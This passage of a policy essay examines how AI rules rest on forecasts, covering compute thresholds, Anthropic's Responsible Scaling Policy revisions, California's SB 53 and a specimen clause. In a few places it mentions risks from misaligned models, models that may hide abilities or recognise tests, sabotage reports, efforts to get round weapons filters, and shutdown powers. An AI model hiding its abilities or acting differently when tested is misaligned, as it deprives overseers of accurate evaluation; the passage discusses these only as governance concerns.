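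The two results are compatible because the papers use different criteria. Productivity determines whether the regulator can keep a promise about risk, but it hardly changes which feasible division of computing power is best. A rule with little regret can therefore still be unsafe. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, one of the chosen rules has zero regret because no feasible alternative on the list does better, yet it leaves a 97% probability of catastrophe.

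### Objections

**The analyst chooses the futures.** Someone who wanted a particular rule could therefore get it by adding or removing a future. In the worked example, a regulator who left out the future with unclear tests would choose the capability test, because its greatest regret would then be only four points.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of scenarios can look arbitrary or biased. They propose simulating many combinations of conditions first and using the results to identify which conditions matter. This helps, but somebody still chooses what to vary and by how much. A better defence of using several scenarios is that a single forecast involves the same choice, less visibly. The officials who studied terrorism insurance chose a future in which Congress paid nothing, and that choice became easy to criticise once RAND set it beside the others. Analysts can make manipulation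 harder by reporting which future the result depends on and letting opponents add their own.

**Probabilities for AI progress may be meaningless.** There are no comparable past cases from which to count how often progress stalled. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats AI progress to 2030 as a set of plausible futures without assigning probabilities to them.

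Minimax regret needs no probabilities, so it ignores evidence about which futures are more likely. Anthropic's disclosure made the future with cheaper training more likely, which should count in favour of the capability test, but the greatest regrets in the example stay the same. The method also gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. Break-even probabilities are a reasonable compromise because they require only a rough estimate. A regulator may not know whether the chance of unclear tests is 25% or 40%, but both are above the break-even probability of 18%, so both favour the 10^25 line over the test.

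Some disagreements are about values, and probabilities cannot settle them. If the regulator considered a point of needless burden more than three times as bad as a point of missed danger, the 10^26 line would have the lowest maximum regret. *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (Lempert, 2014) recommends starting with a wide range of ethical and factual views, finding which combinations change the ranking, and looking for an option that people with different views can accept.

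**A rule that works in every future may be too vague to constrain anyone.** "Developers must manage risks responsibly", for example, would suit all five futures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its long-term options open. Few people would oppose that aim, but it does not constrain anyone until a government attaches specific measures to it.

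But vague rules fail the test at the first step, because an analyst cannot simulate a rule without knowing who must do what, and when. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a version of the test that needs no computer, in which the analyst writes a plausible, concrete story where the policy makes the world better. The project thinks many proposals for managing very advanced AI fail at this step.

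Adaptive rules such as "we will respond to new evidence" can sound robust without committing anyone to anything. A binding rule specifies what must be observed, who makes the observation and what action follows. Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of scenarios, and that AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file their planned responses in advance. Companies could post bonds and lose them if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

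Companies have reasons to resist such precision. According to Mengesha, ambiguity helps them in negotiations with regulators and competitors, and badly set triggers cause problems. False alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to loosen it, and missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

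## Revising rules and writing their forecasts down

When a forecast behind a rule fails, rule-makers have five main choices. Each is evidence about what they originally believed.

| Choice | Example | What it suggests about the original belief |
|---|---|---|
| Move the number | The American government raised its MTOPS limit seven times | Officials trusted the measure but misjudged how long the level would last |
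| Change the measure | It replaced MTOPS with a weighted score in 2006 | Officials had expected the old score to keep tracking what mattered |
| Delay the duty | The European Commission proposed postponing the EU's high-risk duties | Drafters had expected the technical standards to be ready sooner |
| Replace the commitment | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026 | The company had counted on help or agreement from others |
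| Leave the rule alone | California has kept its threshold of 10^26 operations | Very little: the forecast may still hold, or nobody may have checked it |

Politics can also explain a revision. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) reports that New York dropped the RAISE Act's coverage of distilled models and its $100 million minimum training cost when it brought the act into line with California's law in March 2026. Nothing suggests that legislators dropped distilled models because they had learned that these models were harmless.

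### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has kept an unusually full public record of how it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table combines Anthropic's log with *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI. The last row draws on Cotra's description of the July 2026 policy.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
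| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set numbered safety levels and promised to pause if safeguards were late |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Doubled the testing interval to six months and widened an exception for cases where competitors lacked safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two and added one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the security standard |
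| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause and added public goals and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified that the research threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
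| Later revision | July 2026 | Compared research progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, instead of the 2018–2024 average |

When Anthropic released version 3.0, it named three expectations that had failed:

- **Clear thresholds.** The company found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", most obviously in biology.
- **Growing consensus.** It had hoped to use each crossing as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Because it was unsure whether its models had crossed, it had a weak case to make.
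- **Government action.** Policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level.

These failures were connected. Anthropic could not build consensus that a threshold had been crossed when it could not demonstrate the crossing, and governments had less reason to act without that consensus. A plan that needs several forecasts to come true in sequence is more likely to fail than a plan that needs only one of them.

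Other expectations proved correct. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. Anthropic doubted it could reach the higher levels alone. It could have defined them loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach its biological and chemical thresholds, but it now only recommends protection against theft by state-level attackers. It publishes its goals for future work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as binding. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which explains how its models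 could cause harm, what safeguards they have and how much risk remains.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold. Anthropic did not abandon work on these risks, since it had already promised reports on sabotage risk for its stronger models. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether it removed the threshold because it was badly designed or because the next model might cross it.

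The July revision probably raised the remaining research threshold, since the fastest sustained pace in a period cannot be slower than the average. Even so, Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Under version 3.0, if a model crosses the research threshold, the company commits to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals but is not required to stop.

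### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defend it mainly as a response to a collective problem, since the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic paused alone, they argue, less careful competitors could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would bring very costly safeguards or a pause. The old policy thus contained a forecast that Anthropic would judge its own models honestly even when it had the most reason not to.

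Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. It had described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many people understood it as binding. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and did not correct it. They also report that Karnofsky himself considers the biggest change in version 3 to be the move away from an implied promise to pause.

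The strength of the charge depends on which version of the policy people relied on. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, from 2024, extended this to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who relied on the 2023 text therefore has a better complaint than someone who read the 2024 text, although Anthropic put the 2024 exception in a footnote.

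Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather Anthropic drop the promise and explain why than keep it and either fall behind or use the exception. They also value Risk Reports, partly because these can cover models that the company uses only internally. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding similar reports, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. It could, for example, have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval before releasing very capable models.

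Their preference for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to keep the old promise. But if there was even a one-in-five chance that it would, the promise gave competitors and officials some reason to prepare for a pause. An actual pause would also have been a strong public signal, and Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect. Version 3.0 therefore relies on a new forecast that publicity will put enough pressure on Anthropic and governments to make up for the missing promise.

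Williams and Freund also argued that a company with this view of the problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, later did more of this by proposing principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By then the political climate had also begun to change, at least in California, so Anthropic's expectation of government action may have been more premature than wrong.

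### Legal powers to revise a threshold

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act, a rule that the Commission makes itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change. The EU's legislators therefore expected the number to go out of date and chose in advance who would correct it. They could not ensure that the Commission would use this power, and the threshold was still 10^25 in August 2026.

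California's legislature kept the power to decide which developers SB 53 covers. A draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust this by regulation, but amendments replaced that provision with a yearly report to the legislature from the state's Department of Technology, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department's recommendations should also make "frontier model" apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That wording concerns how advanced models are, not how dangerous they are, so the department could reasonably recommend a higher compute threshold if training runs kept growing. In 2026 the aims of covering the most advanced models and covering dangerous ones happened to agree, because some frontier models had used less than 10^26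 operations.

Another instruction could keep the threshold at 10^26. The department must follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with the act's purposes. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same number. If Congress adopted the bill, the department would have a legal reason to keep the threshold whether or not new evidence supported it.

The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face hack and six months before Anthropic disclosed how little computation its models needed. The department must assess recent evidence, so it can still consider both. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official register entry, lists a report every January until 2039 and gives no end date.

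A yearly report does not guarantee a yearly correction to the threshold. If the legislature amended the law in 2027 on SB 53's September-to-January timetable, a new threshold would apply from January 2028, almost 13 months after Anthropic's disclosure. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, it would fall by a factor of about 3 to 12 in that time.

### California's review in 2026

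A separate review moved faster. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, two years after he vetoed tougher ones, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations two months later, with advice from four outside experts. The table lists the main recommendations, as described by the Governor of California and in the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch…* (2026). The last column is an inference.

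| Recommendation | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| The state sets baseline safety standards for all AI companies | Officials can write useful standards before the technology changes |
| Independent auditors test models during training, development and deployment | Enough qualified auditors exist, and they can find dangerous abilities |
| Companies report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days | Companies recognise an incident quickly, and two days is soon enough to respond |
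| Officials can order an emergency shutdown | They learn of the danger while a shutdown would still contain it |
| Officials can cap the use of AI to design its own successors | They can measure how much of this work AI is doing |

Some of the other proposals would make these forecasts more likely to hold. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and show that they can shut down their large systems. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, because an auditor that depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

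Neither list of recommendations includes a new compute threshold. But standards for all AI companies would make the threshold much less important, since some duties would apply even to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations. Its members can introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

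A week before the recommendations came out, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, its study of how to implement SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a first step and warn that early decisions will affect how California manages AI risk for years. Those decisions include which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The warning is a forecast that early choices will be hard to undo. If the forecast is right, the state should take more care over its first definitions than a yearly review might suggest is necessary.

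Under the study's approach, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices, and government checks what they report. This assumes that the state can find people able to do the checking. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and will have to respond if AI fully automates AI research.

### Ways to make forecasts explicit

The simplest way is to publish a list of assumptions with the rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as abilities changing suddenly as models grow, or models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. This lets critics dispute one claim at a time. A legislature could similarly state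 in its findings, for example, that it expects models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to remain unable to help novices make biological weapons until 2028.

The date in that example lets readers check later whether the forecast was right. Anthropic also attached dates to some of its Roadmap goals. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a target date of January 1, 2027 and "moderate confidence" of success. The company met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. The goal had a date, a test and a level of confidence, which most AI rules lack. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and a percentage would have been more useful than "moderate" because readers could compare many percentage forecasts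 with what happened.

A rule can also name signposts, which are developments that require a review when they occur. A scheduled review like California's happens whether or not anything has changed, and may come months too late. A review tied to a signpost starts when the evidence appears, provided that someone is required to collect it. The two work well together, since a scheduled review can catch changes that nobody thought to list.

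Another option is a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. That threshold would have been about 2×10^24 operations in October 2023, 4.6×10^25 after Grok-3 in February 2025, and 5×10^25 in July 2026. It would have kept up with the frontier but left steadily larger models unregulated. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that Congress ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a definition based on capabilities, with a process for updating it. Such a definition would track danger better than a compute threshold if the capability tests worked.

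Finally, a rule can expire unless lawmakers renew it. What happens on expiry matters as much as the date. If the duties end, opponents only need to delay the renewal vote, but if a stricter rule takes over, delay favours the stricter rule's supporters.

### A specimen clause

The following invented clause combines several of these devices. Suppose a legislature adopted it on October 30, 2023, the day President Biden signed his executive order.

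1. The duties in this act apply to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
2. The legislature chose this number because it expects that:
   - a developer will first exceed it during 2024;
   - developers will release no more than 20 such models a year;
   - after the first one, no model trained with less will set a record on a capability index chosen by the agency.
3. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a developer must report the total to the agency.
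4. If any of these expectations proves false, the agency must publish a review within 90 days. It may lower the threshold by regulation, but only the legislature may raise it.
5. The threshold expires after two years. Unless the legislature renews it with new expectations, it falls to 10^25.

The table shows how the clause would have worked if the legislature had renewed the threshold in 2025 and left the second and third expectations unchanged.

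| Date | Event | Effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4, at about 2×10^25 operations, is the largest known run | No existing model has duties |
| End of 2024 | No model is known to have exceeded 10^26 | The first expectation fails, and the agency must publish a review by the end of March |
| February 2025 | Grok-3 exceeds the threshold | The duties apply for the first time, and the agency has little reason to change the number |
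| October 2025 | The threshold reaches its expiry date | The legislature must renew it or let it fall to 10^25 |
| During 2026 | Some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations set records | The third expectation fails, if it has not already, and the agency can lower the threshold |
| December 2026 | Anthropic discloses the low totals publicly | The agency already has them |

The second expectation would probably have held throughout. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated that only a few models were above 10^26 in October 2025, when the legislature had to decide on renewal. Letting the threshold fall to 10^25 would have covered at least 33 models, some of them no longer advanced.

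The third expectation is the most useful, because it would have revealed the weakening link between computation and capability. It might have failed as early as April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. That model predicted text hardly better than the much older GPT-4o, so it may have used less than 10^26 operations in total. OpenAI has not published the figure, but clause 3 would have required it to tell the agency if the total was above 10^25.

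The clause has its own weaknesses. It assumes that record-setting models will need more than 10^25 operations, since developers would not have to report smaller runs. It also depends on a good capability index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index did not yet exist in 2023. Because the clause does not change what counts as an incident, it would have done nothing about the July 2026 hack.

### The costs of explicit forecasts

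Once a forecast is published, developers know which results would lead to stricter rules. Under the specimen clause, a company could keep the threshold from being lowered by withholding a small but very capable model from the index or using it only internally. An agency could reduce this problem by requiring scores for internal models too, though it would then depend on companies to disclose them.

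People who expect others to grade their forecasts may also choose easy ones. One of Anthropic's first Roadmap goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic met that goal in about six weeks, because launching a project is much easier than making it succeed. It then replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

A rule that is easy to revise can keep up with events, but it is also easier to weaken. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened oversight or removed ambiguity, but the same freedom let the company drop a research threshold as its models approached it. Regulators who could revise rules as easily would face lobbying, although companies do not always ask for weaker rules. OpenAI, for example, asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. The specimen clause guards against weakening by letting the agency lower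 the threshold but not raise it. But if the agency lowered it by mistake, small developers would bear the cost until the legislature acted.

Rules that are hard to revise can hold people to a mistake, such as Anthropic's security requirement, which Karnofsky thought the company could not meet in time. They can also make companies' disclosures less reliable, because a company that cannot meet a duty has a reason not to admit that the duty applies.

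A waiting period is a possible compromise. A company could strengthen its policy at once, but would have to publish any weaker version 90 days before it took effect, along with the forecast that had failed and the evidence against that forecast. Under such a rule, the parts of version 3.0 that weakened Anthropic's policy would have applied from May 25, 2026 instead of February 24. Until then, Anthropic would have had to judge each new model against the old research threshold, and outsiders could have challenged its reasons for removing that threshold.
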